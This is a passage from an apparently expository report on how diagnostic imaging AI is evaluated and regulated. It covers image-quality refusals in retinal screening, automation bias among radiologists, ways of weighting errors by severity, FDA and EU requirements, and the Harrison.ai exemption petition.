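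Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the same product at a German diabetes hospital. Staff did not give dilating drops or retake images after the software had rejected them. They argued that a screening service should work without an eye doctor present, and drops can be risky for some patients. Of 875 patients, 555 (63.4%) got a result. The software rejected the images of 228 (26.1%), and staff could not get a full set of photographs from the other 92 (10.5%).

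A looser quality check would not have helped much. Ophthalmologists could read photographs that the software had refused in only 5.1% of cases. Practice helped more. On one medical student's first day with the camera, the software refused 46.9% of patients, and by the fourth day it refused none. After a 196-day gap during the pandemic, the rate rose to 18.8%.

### How leaving out refusals flatters a product

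Poor images are more common in some groups of patients than in others. In the German study, patients who got a result had a mean age of 46, while those the software refused had a mean age of 61. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. For the right eye, the figure was 32% of 68 patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding these people removes many of the patients who most need the test.

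The software's four-level grade exactly matched the ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of patients with a result and 34.2% of all examined patients. Hunfeld and colleagues report a sensitivity of 94.4% for severe disease, but this excludes patients whose images the software refused and those who were not photographed. Including these patients lowered sensitivity and specificity at every grade.

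*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) shows how the losses can add up. The study enrolled 1,589 adults in Liberia. It excluded 232 because eye conditions prevented a good enough photograph, and another 159 had no gradable eye, so the accuracy figures cover 1,198 people, about three quarters of those enrolled. Of the 80 people known to have diabetes who remained after the initial exclusions, 28 had no gradable eye, so the practical failure rate for this group was at least 35%, whatever the accuracy figures were.

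Comparisons between products have a similar weakness. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) compared IDx-DR with a rival, RetCAD, on images from 758 patients. These images had all passed IDx-DR's quality check, and the researchers excluded another 21 patients whose images RetCAD rejected. They acknowledge that this prevented a fair comparison of how the two products handle poor images. A hospital choosing between them would need to know each product's coverage on the same unselected patients, as well as its accuracy on the images that both accept.

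### Google's retinal system in Thailand

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and a patient could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read a photograph. Google's software was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics and interviewed them. They found that the model required better images than busy clinics with few resources could reliably produce.

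MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and the extra appointments were pointless. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing the pictures. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

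The quality check worked as intended, since the developers had designed it to protect accuracy. A laboratory test on good photographs would not have revealed the drawback. Google's team responded by designing new procedures with clinic staff, and one idea was to train nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. That would raise coverage, but the classifier would then score images it was designed to refuse, so the error on accepted cases would need measuring again.

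A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), had better results using the system for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system's sensitivity for disease that threatens vision was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safety measure, and specificity was almost identical. But the study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, and its 31.5% referral rate combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight.

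Refusals remained common in later use. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Google's system classed images from 947 of 4,537 patients (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders did so for 596 (13.1%). At least 351 patients had photographs that people could grade but the software rejected. Other clinics struggle to take usable photographs. The Hospitalist describes a Temple University study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable. Screening went better in specialty clinics with a trained photographer.

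### Whether readers overrule wrong advice

A clinician who makes the final decision can ignore a wrong result, but automation bias makes this safeguard less dependable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes in detail the best-known radiology experiment on this bias, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023).

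Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
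|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably helped the readers, so the drop overstates how much the wrong ones hurt them compared with reading alone. But even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often. We can't be sure how radiologists would behave with a product that is wrong once in a thousand images, but they would have much less reason to stay alert.

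A smaller experiment was more encouraging about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With about three readers in each group, one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could have changed the result a lot.

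Warning clinicians may not be enough to make them catch the AI's mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reviews an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. It also cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to make mistakes on hard cases. An ordinary reader study would report the improvement but could easily miss the mistakes. Five radiology societies had already cautioned in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024) that recent studies cast doubt on whether a reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

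### Obvious errors that nobody sees

By definition, an implausible error should be easier for a clinician to catch than a subtle one. Some of the false aneurysm marks were on normal variations in the arteries that look somewhat like aneurysms, but the marks didn't sway the most experienced readers. A mark on a healthy, ordinary artery would presumably sway even fewer readers. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that a "silly false positive" is easy to dismiss, but she worried that the radiologist may then dismiss the software's correct results as well.

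This argument works best for false alarms, which direct the reader to the place where the mistake is. When the software misses a finding, it marks nothing, so the reader has to notice the disease independently, perhaps after the negative result has made it seem less likely. The radiologists who overlooked the gorilla missed something very large even without misleading software.

An obvious error by triage software can cause harm even if the radiologist catches it on opening the image. Suppose a radiologist reads one X-ray every three minutes, and an X-ray of a collapsed lung has ten others ahead of it. It would normally wait half an hour. If the software misses the collapsed lung and moves 20 flagged X-rays ahead of it, the wait becomes an hour and a half. A test of triage software should therefore measure the delay for missed cases as well as the time saved for flagged ones.

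In some services, nobody rereads a negative result. *Automatic detection of 39 fundus diseases and conditions in retinal photographs* (2021) describes software that sorted retinal photographs of 3,610 people at seven hospitals and health centres in China. It sent 1,958 people's images to specialists, returned 341 people's because they were blurred, and classed the other 1,311 people as not needing referral. Specialists reviewed those 1,311 for the study and found that 11 (under 1%) did need referral. In ordinary use, nobody would have caught these errors, however obvious the disease was.

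With autonomous products, no specialist reviews the images behind negative results. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's figure that more than 1,000 clinics use one such product, IDx-DR. In the 2018 trial, IDx-DR missed one of the 38 people with sight-threatening disease. An eye specialist might have seen the problem at a glance, but in ordinary use none would have looked at the photograph.

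### Testing the software, the refusal rule and the reader together

Before sale, a manufacturer can test how well clinicians catch the software's errors by planting known errors among correct results and measuring how often clinicians overrule them. The planted errors should include the implausible failures that earlier stress tests confirmed. If the software fails once in 1,000 images, 20 radiologists reading 200 images each will see only about four errors in total, so testers have to plant errors at a higher rate. The higher rate probably makes the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

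Scoring can also overstate automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the software's wrong suggestion, but some trainees might have made the same mistake unaided. Testers can separate such mistakes from automation bias with a reader study in which clinicians also read the images without the software. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, ran one on mammograms, but half of their cases had cancer, far more than in real screening, and readers who expect cancer may behave differently.

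The rate of implausible errors that actually affect patients is

R = e × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

where e is the software's rate of such errors with no safeguards, r is the share of them that the refusal rule stops, and c is the share of the rest that a clinician catches in time. The following figures are invented.

| Product | e, per million images | r | c | R, per million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
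| Assists a radiologist | 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 50 |
| Works autonomously | 200 | 50% | 0% | 100 |

The product that assists a radiologist makes five times as many implausible errors but harms half as many patients. This result assumes that radiologists catch 90% of the errors, a rate the manufacturer may have measured on sharp images. If most of the errors that get past the refusal rule are on slightly blurred images, and tired radiologists catch only 60% of those, R rises to 200 and the autonomous product becomes the safer one. Multiplying figures from separate tests is therefore unsafe, and the manufacturer has to measure the catch rate on the errors its own refusal rule lets through.

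It should also run the complete system in clinics like those of its customers, with their cameras and staff and a written rule for retakes. The results should classify every enrolled patient as correctly diagnosed, wrongly diagnosed, refused and then examined, or refused and lost. This trial would expose a refusal rate like the one in Thailand before anyone bought the product. It would be too small to measure very rare errors, so the planted-error test is still necessary. If a hospital later loosens the quality check to avoid sending patients away, its radiologists will face errors that neither test included.

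## What regulators ask for before sale

A manufacturer that ran all of these tests would do more than the law requires. Regulators in the United States and Europe ask for evidence of accuracy, results by subgroup and an analysis of what could go wrong. They set no limit on implausible errors and let the manufacturer decide whether to test degraded images.

### Substantial equivalence

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), general controls are enough to make class I devices reasonably safe and effective, class II devices also need special controls, and class III devices need premarket approval. General controls include registering the product and following good manufacturing practice. Special controls are extra requirements specific to a type of device. The FDA has put the four main types of diagnostic radiology software in class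 II, so most of these products reach the market through a 510(k).

Manufacturers can't avoid this by calling their software a decision aid. The law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

In a 510(k), the manufacturer picks a predicate, an older product legally on the market, and shows that the new product has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness and that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA then decides whether the two are substantially equivalent.

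This comparison can rely entirely on average figures. If nobody tested the predicate on blurred X-rays, the new product has no result on them to match. Two classifiers with the same sensitivity can also miss different patients, as the work on error consistency showed, so a new product can be equivalent to its predicate on average and still make absurd mistakes that the predicate doesn't.

### The special controls for radiology software

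The special controls add requirements that don't depend on the predicate. The eCFR has a separate rule for each type of software.

| Rule (21 CFR) | What the software does | What the manufacturer's tests must show |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Characterises lesions that may be cancer | Readers do better with it |
| 892.2070 | Marks places on an image that may be abnormal | Readers do better with it |
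| 892.2080 | Moves urgent cases up the queue | Triage works, for example because clinicians review urgent images sooner |
| 892.2090 | Finds and characterises lesions, fractures and other findings | Readers detect or diagnose better with it |

All four rules also require the manufacturer to test the software by itself. For the three types that help with reading, the rules list acceptable measures of accuracy, including the ROC curve, sensitivity and specificity, all of which are averages.

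The test set must also contain enough cases from "important cohorts", such as "subsets defined by image acquisition characteristics". Noisy or blurred images could be such a subset, in which case the manufacturer would need enough to estimate the software's performance on them, with a confidence interval.

The rules don't set a minimum number of images or a maximum error rate, and the manufacturer proposes which cohorts are important. Suppose a test set includes 30 diseased X-rays from portable machines, and the software finds disease in 27 of them. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. This meets the requirement to characterise the software's performance on portable X-rays, even if the manufacturer hasn't checked whether any of the three misses was obvious. A manufacturer could also group its test images by scanner brand and never separate the poor images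 from the good ones.

Rule 892.2090 also requires the test set to represent typical patients, and the manufacturer may enrich it only to get enough cases from important cohorts. This is sensible for estimating accuracy, because a set full of difficult images would give a misleading average. A manufacturer that wanted to test hundreds of degraded images would have to argue that they are an important cohort or, more simply, run the stress test separately.

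The manufacturer must also submit a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the product could cause harm. This requirement comes closest to covering implausible errors, because the analysis can include a serious failure no matter how rare it is. But the rules don't specify how to look for hazards, and a manufacturer that has never tried the software on a badly exposed X-ray may not know of any failure to list.

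The last relevant requirement is that the labelling describe situations in which the software "may fail or may not operate at its expected performance level". All four FDA rules give poor image quality as an example. But a manufacturer can satisfy this requirement with a general warning that accuracy may be lower on poor images, which doesn't help a radiologist decide whether to trust the result for a slightly blurred X-ray. A useful warning would give the amount of blur at which the software starts to fail, which the manufacturer can only find with a stress test.

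None of the four rules requires manufacturers to collect data after the sale. When the FDA moved medical image analysers (the products under 892.2070) into class II, a commenter asked it to require such data when necessary, so that the agency could compare performance in clinics with the original test results (Federal Register, 2020). The final rule does not include this requirement.

### The FDA's guidance on AI

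The special controls leave many details open, and the FDA fills in some of them with guidance. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is meant to be its main guidance on AI products, but it is still a draft, issued on 7 January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation".

The FDA's draft guidance recommends what a manufacturer should include in its application and how it should design, develop and maintain an AI-enabled device throughout the device's life (Federal Register notice, 2025). The 67-page draft covers the user interface, risks and data management (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It doesn't set a maximum rate for implausible errors.

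The FDA has been slow to finish the guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version only on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, said the centre still planned to issue it (MedTech Dive). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved the document up to its top priorities in its list for the next fiscal year, published on 1 October 2026. A final version is therefore likely by autumn 2027, but the top-priority list also includes a document left over from the year before, so a delay is possible.

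Even the final version will be advice, because guidance documents create no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. But a manufacturer that ignores one has to persuade the FDA's reviewers that its own approach is as good. On 7 January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq.

### Predetermined change control plans

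A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect a product's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a network can easily be such a change. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another application. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), sets out what the agency expects.

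Most products do not yet have a plan. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, and the records for 12 of them mentioned one.

The plans let a manufacturer that finds a fault retrain the network and send out the correction sooner. But retraining can introduce new faults without changing average performance, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with networks that differed only by chance. Suppose the old version of a product finds disease in 930 of 1,000 diseased images and the new one finds it in 932. The new version may have found 30 faint cases that the old one missed and missed 28 that the old one found. If some of those 28 are obvious, the update has made the product more dangerous, but it would pass any test that compares the two sensitivities.

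The manufacturer can check this by listing every image that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and asking radiologists to read them. This example has only 28 such images, so reading them would take a few hours. A regulator could make this list a condition of every plan.

The most recent special controls for software with a plan don't go that far. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* (2026) applies to software that measures things in images, not to diagnostic classifiers. Manufacturers must assess the risks of each planned change, and the label must include a version history and a summary of current performance. The rule also explicitly requires test images independent of the training data, which the four rules for diagnostic software do not. A version history would be useful for classifiers too,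 because a hospital that notices a strange error could check whether it began with an update.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts more weight on the manufacturer's reasoning about risk. It places software that informs diagnosis in risk class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence for software in class IIa or above.

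One part of that evidence is the clinical evaluation. The manufacturer plans it, gathers clinical data on the product (or on an equivalent one, if it can justify the comparison), judges the quality of the data and writes a report. For diagnostic software, the report normally has to show that the output relates to a real clinical condition, that the software computes it reliably, and that it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. The manufacturer decides how much evidence is enough, must justify that decision, and must keep the evaluation up to date after sale. It can meet most of these requirements with sensitivity, specificity and AUC.

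Risk management requirements are more likely to cover implausible errors. The manufacturer must identify the known and foreseeable hazards of its product, estimate the risks and reduce them as far as possible. A manufacturer could hardly claim that failures on poor images were unforeseeable after years of published research on noise, blur and unfamiliar scanners.

The regulation also ranks the remedies. The manufacturer should first make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. If a classifier misses fractures on blurred X-rays, the manufacturer should first try retraining it, then add a quality check that rejects blurred images, and then warn users about any remaining errors. This is stricter than the US labelling requirement, which a manufacturer can meet with the warning alone.

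Manufacturers' risk estimates are the weak point. The regulation defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so rarity can offset severity, as with the scores in the hip audit. Manufacturers also have to estimate that probability, and the usual test sets are far too small for this. Much therefore depends on the notified body's judgement, which the public can rarely check because the EU requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices.

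The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical software that needs assessment by a notified body. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The manufacturer must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from its surroundings.

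An underexposed X-ray fits that description well, so Article 15 is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring robustness on degraded images. But it doesn't define how resilient a system must be or how to measure resilience. The Act leaves that largely to technical standards and to benchmarks that the European Commission is supposed to encourage. If those benchmarks report an average over many corruptions, as ImageNet-C does, a manufacturer could meet the robustness requirement with an average figure. This would be harder if the standard included the error on the worst corruption or a flip rate.

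These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Products already on sale by then are largely exempt until their manufacturers change the design significantly.

The same network can go through both the US and European systems. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced that the FDA had cleared its Chest XRay, which marks four kinds of abnormality, including nodules and signs of a collapsed lung. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), European customers already use a CE-marked version with the same underlying model, which analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. If the model made an implausible error on one examination in 10,000,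 it would produce about 280 wrong results a year in Europe.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under rules from 2002, which derive from older EU law, and accepts products with a CE mark. A manufacturer can therefore usually sell there using its EU evidence. The UK has no separate robustness requirement for diagnostic AI. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is working on reforms. At a recent industry conference, MHRA and FDA officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI (RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

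### A chest X-ray product cleared in 2026

The FDA publishes a short summary, written by the manufacturer, for most products it clears. The summary for qXR-Detect, from the Indian company Qure.ai, is a good example of what a hospital can learn from one. The FDA (2026) cleared the product on 16 January 2026 under rule 892.2070. qXR-Detect highlights suspicious areas on adults' chest X-rays and sorts them into six categories: lung; pleura (the lining around the lungs); bone; the heart and the centre of the chest; hardware, such as tubes and implants; and other. Emergency physicians, family doctors and radiologists can use it, and they see its marks while they read the X-ray.

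The predicate is Chest-CAD, made by Imagen Technologies. A table compares the two products' intended uses, patients, users and software. It lists the machine learning method for both as "Deep Learning", which is true of nearly every modern classifier. The summary gives no performance figures for Chest-CAD, so a reader can't compare the two products' accuracy or the kinds of mistake they make.

Qure.ai trained the network on about 2.5 million X-rays from the United States, the EU, India, Vietnam and Brazil. It then ran a standalone test and a reader study.

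| | Standalone test | Reader study |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Number not given | 301 |
| Readers | None | 18 |
| Main measure | AUC for each category | wAFROC |
| Main result | From 0.879 (bone) to 0.958 (hardware) | 0.689 without the software, 0.751 with it |
| Results by age, sex or scanner | None | None |
| Results by image quality | None | None |

The reader study was fully crossed, with at least 28 days between each reader's two readings of the same X-ray. Its main measure, wAFROC, is similar to AUC but also accounts for location. It is roughly the chance that a reader marks a real finding in the right place, and marks it more confidently than anything they mark on an X-ray with no findings.

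The software clearly helped. Readers' average sensitivity rose from 89.0% to 93.4% and their specificity from 55.6% to 62.2%. They also made fewer false marks, 0.33 per image instead of 0.42. Seventeen of the 18 readers improved. The gain was smallest for hardware, where wAFROC rose only from 0.723 to 0.733. (The text and a table in the summary disagree about the upper limit for the overall score with the software. The text gives 0.829, which is also the upper limit for lung findings, so someone probably copied the wrong number. The table's 0.798 fits the other figures.)

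This is respectable evidence that the product helps the average reader, which is what the rule requires. But it gives a hospital almost no information about implausible errors. We don't know what the software missed, or whether the readers would have seen it anyway. Even if the software had made no implausible errors on the 301 X-rays, the true rate could have been as high as 1%.

The standalone test was probably much larger, with about 2,000 X-rays or more, judging by the narrow confidence intervals around the AUCs. Most came from 40 US states, about half were of men, and ages ranged from 22 to over 85. This variety is useful, but the summary doesn't break down the results by state, sex or age. It also gives no standalone sensitivity or specificity at the product's operating point, which a hospital would want to see after what happened to the Adelaide hip classifier at Stanford.

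Qure.ai may have measured results that don't appear in the summary, since the FDA's reviewers see a much longer confidential file. Rule 892.2070 also requires the product's labelling to summarise results by subgroup and to warn about situations in which the software may fail. A hospital should therefore ask for the full instructions for use before it buys, and check them for results on poor images.

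The clearance also covers a change control plan with two planned changes. Qure.ai may retrain the network on new X-rays, and it may replace the part that extracts image features, currently a conventional convolutional network, with a vision transformer. The main risk listed for the second change is "new failure modes". To control that risk, Qure.ai will check that the parts of the software work together and compare the new version with the old one on the same measures and datasets.

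Comparing the new version with the old one is a weak defence against new failure modes. The measures include AUC, sensitivity, specificity and an analysis of subgroups, and the new version must not get worse in any of the six categories. But it could start missing a few obvious collapsed lungs and still improve in the pleura category as a whole. If the old test set contains few poor-quality images, retesting on it won't reveal a new weakness on them either.

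The new design might well be more robust, as the vision transformer was in the chest X-ray tests by Islam and colleagues, but Qure.ai would need to test its own version. The published plan does not commit the company to testing on altered images.

### Cleared products as a group

The size of the qXR-Detect reader study is not unusual. For another chest X-ray product, cleared in 2023, 24 radiologists read 300 X-rays, according to the record held by Innolitics. Their wAFROC rose from 0.821 to 0.893 with the software. They started higher than Qure.ai's readers, perhaps because all of them were radiologists, so the two sets of scores don't show which product is better.

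The 2023 record includes a more informative standalone test. The manufacturer ran the software on 3,000 X-rays and reported a sensitivity of 92.6%, a specificity of 93.3% and an AUC of 0.974. A test of that size must have produced many errors. Listing them and noting which of those images radiologists found easy would have taken little extra work. If the FDA asked every manufacturer for such a list, it would learn something about implausible errors from tests that companies already run.

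Many products come with less evidence than either of these. The analysis that Hayes described found clinical performance studies for only a little over half of AI devices. For the rest, a hospital can't check average accuracy in a clinical study, so it is unlikely to learn about rare errors.

Of the 86 AI devices that Innolitics counted in the second quarter of 2026, 84 went through the 510(k) process. Twelve of those were Special 510(k)s, a shorter type of application for changes to a manufacturer's own product. Some covered changes to the software's outputs or extended its use to new groups of patients. A new group of patients is a good reason to repeat a stress test, because it can bring new anatomy and new kinds of poor-quality images.

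A product could make implausible errors for years without being recalled, because a recall usually begins with someone noticing a fault and reporting it. The FDA reminded Qure.ai in its clearance letter that it must report adverse events related to its device. But if a radiologist overrules an absurd result, the patient comes to no harm and there is often nothing to report. If the radiologist accepts it, the patient may learn months later that a doctor missed the disease, and by then nobody may remember what the software showed. Hospitals could collect better evidence by logging every result that a radiologist overrules and sending the obvious mistakes to the manufacturer.

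## Should average performance be enough for approval?

Neither US nor EU rules limit implausible errors, so a product can reach the market mainly on good averages. The argument for leaving the rules that way is short:

1. The product makes fewer errors than clinicians do.
2. Fewer errors mean less harm.
3. Delay costs patients, because clinicians go on making errors that the product would have prevented.
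4. Regulators should therefore approve the product.

Manufacturers can often show that a product makes fewer errors than the clinicians they recruited, at least on the images they tested. Delaying approval harms patients if the product would help them, though few products have had a prospective trial that could show how much they help. The claim that fewer errors mean less harm is more doubtful, because it assumes the errors are about equally serious.

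### Weighing errors by severity

Suppose radiologists miss 50 minor findings and no gross ones in every 10,000 X-rays, while an AI product misses 30 minor findings and two gross ones, such as a fully collapsed lung that almost any doctor would see. The product makes 32 errors and the radiologists make 50, so the product does better in any comparison that counts errors equally.

Suppose a gross miss does w times as much harm as a minor miss. Per 10,000 X-rays, the radiologists' errors then do as much harm as 50 minor misses, and the product's errors do as much as 30 + 2w. These totals are equal when w is 10. If w is greater than 10, the product does more harm than the radiologists despite making fewer errors.

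| Harm of a gross miss (w) | Radiologists' harm per 10,000 X-rays | Product's harm per 10,000 X-rays | Effect of using the product on five million X-rays a year, in minor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 32 | 9,000 fewer |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 5,000 fewer |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | No change |
| 20 | 50 | 70 | 10,000 more |
| 40 | 50 | 110 | 30,000 more |

One way to choose w is to compare how often each kind of miss leads to death or serious injury. If one minor miss in 200 and one gross miss in five led to such harm, w would be 40.

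The verdict also depends on facts that ordinary tests don't measure. If the radiologists also missed one gross finding per 10,000 X-rays, the break-even value of w would rise to 20. If they missed two, the product would be better whatever w was. If a radiologist checked the product's results and caught nine in ten of its gross misses but none of the minor ones, the break-even value would be 100. Error rates that would be unacceptable in software that works alone could therefore be acceptable in software that assists a radiologist.

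Even if everyone agreed on w, a test of 10,000 X-rays might not settle the question. Two gross misses in a test of that size are consistent with a true rate from about 0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000. The break-even value of w is about 83 at the lowest of those rates and about 3 at the highest.

### The best defence of averages

People disagree about how severe errors are. A doctor who sets the severity weight w at 5 and a colleague who sets it at 20 would reach opposite verdicts on this product from the same results, and the manufacturer would have good reason to prefer the lower weight. Counting errors equally avoids this dispute and prevents anyone from adjusting the method after seeing the results.

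But counting every error equally also assigns a weight, w = 1, and hardly any doctor would say that missing a collapsed lung is no worse than missing a minor finding. A regulator that doesn't want to choose a single value of w could ask for results at several, as in the table, and approve a product without further argument if it does less harm at every value.

Demanding almost no gross errors would also hold software to a standard that no clinician meets. Most of the radiologists in the gorilla experiment missed the gorilla, and nobody concluded that they should stop reading scans. Proving that gross errors are rare is also slow, because a manufacturer needs about 30,000 images without one to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If w is really 5, each year spent collecting that proof harms patients as much as 5,000 minor misses would.

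This is a good argument against demanding zero gross errors, but not against counting them. A regulator could compare the product's rate of gross errors with the clinicians' rate. If the product makes fewer errors of every severity, it does less harm at any value of w. The regulator has to weigh severity only when a product makes fewer minor errors but more gross ones.

Measuring the clinicians' rate of gross errors need not take much more work. When a manufacturer compares its software's findings with old radiology reports and sends the disagreements to a panel, the panel can also mark the cases in which the report was grossly wrong and the software was right. Suppose it finds three gross errors by the software and eight in the reports among 30,000 images. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), but the regulator would at least know that the software's gross errors were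 not far more common than the radiologists'. The comparison leaves out images that both got wrong, but those would add equally to both counts.

### The Harrison.ai petition

A dispute in the United States in 2025 and 2026 concerned how much a regulator should trust a company's record and how much it should check before sale. Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading chest X-rays and brain CT scans, petitioned the FDA on 22 October 2025 to drop the 510(k) requirement for many new radiology products. The government had proposed lifting the same kind of review during the COVID-19 emergency, but the next administration abandoned the plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

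Harrison.ai's petition covered the four main types of diagnostic radiology software. According to the Federal Register notice, a company with one clearance for triage software could have sold further triage products without a new 510(k). A company with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have done the same across all three remaining types. So a firm with clearance for a tool that marks nodules on chest X-rays could then have sold one for assessing whether a breast lesion is cancer.

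In return, companies would have accepted new duties, which the American College of Radiology, or ACR (2026), lists in its comments on the petition. Manufacturers would have had to monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the AI's results, and put the instructions for use inside the software. They would also have had to limit supply to sites that trained their staff and whose users could interpret the images without the product. The existing special controls, including the required tests, would still have applied, but the FDA would not have reviewed the test results before sale.

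By law, if the FDA does not answer such a petition within 180 days, the exemption takes effect automatically. In this case, that would have happened around 20 April 2026.

#### The company's case

Harrison.ai mainly argues that delay is harmful. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It describes rural hospitals where nobody reads a night-time chest X-ray until much later. It also argues that US hospitals have to do without software that is in use in Sydney and London and checks for more than 100 findings at once.

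Harrison.ai blames the shortage of such software on narrow clearances. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company's complaint that manufacturers have to seek approval one finding at a time, although radiologists look for many findings in every image. The company also points out that the FDA counts withdrawn applications but does not systematically count products from which companies remove findings to satisfy reviewers. The statistics therefore leave out patients who would have benefited from the removed findings.

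Harrison.ai already had nine clearances, so it would have gained commercially from the exemption. But the cost it describes is real for any product that works. The weakness of its case is that the benefit depends on the next product being as good as the last, which radiologists disputed.

#### The radiologists' comments

RSNA (2026), which represents more than 52,000 radiologists and other imaging professionals, opposed the petition. It argued that AI failures in radiology can go unnoticed because a missed finding or a wrongly ordered queue doesn't look like a malfunction. It also rejected the idea that one product's clearance is assurance about the next. Mammograms, CT scans and MRI scans rely on different physics and have different artefacts, so each new use can fail in its own ways.

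RSNA defended the existing system only in part. It accepted that freezing a model after clearance can increase risk when patients and scanners change, and wanted the FDA to require change control plans. Under its proposal, manufacturers and hospitals would report unexpected behaviour to the agency, and manufacturers would have to test relevant subgroups and publish a history of every version.

ACR took no outright position on the exemption but told the FDA which requirements to add if it granted it. A company's earlier clearance would have to be for the same type of device, with similar technology and in a similar area of medicine. A clearance for chest X-rays, for example, would not cover chest CT. Manufacturers would also have to join an independent national registry that reports performance by patient group and technical conditions. ACR runs a registry of this kind, so it has a stake in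 that proposal too.

Its members' most practical objection to ending FDA review was that hospitals would have to do more checking themselves, and nobody pays them for it. A large teaching hospital might manage, but most small practices would have to take the manufacturer's word.

Opposition came from industry as well as doctors. RevealDx, which had just won a clearance of its own, warned that some exemptions for diagnostic products could be "dangerous to the public", according to Radiology Business.

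#### The FDA's refusal

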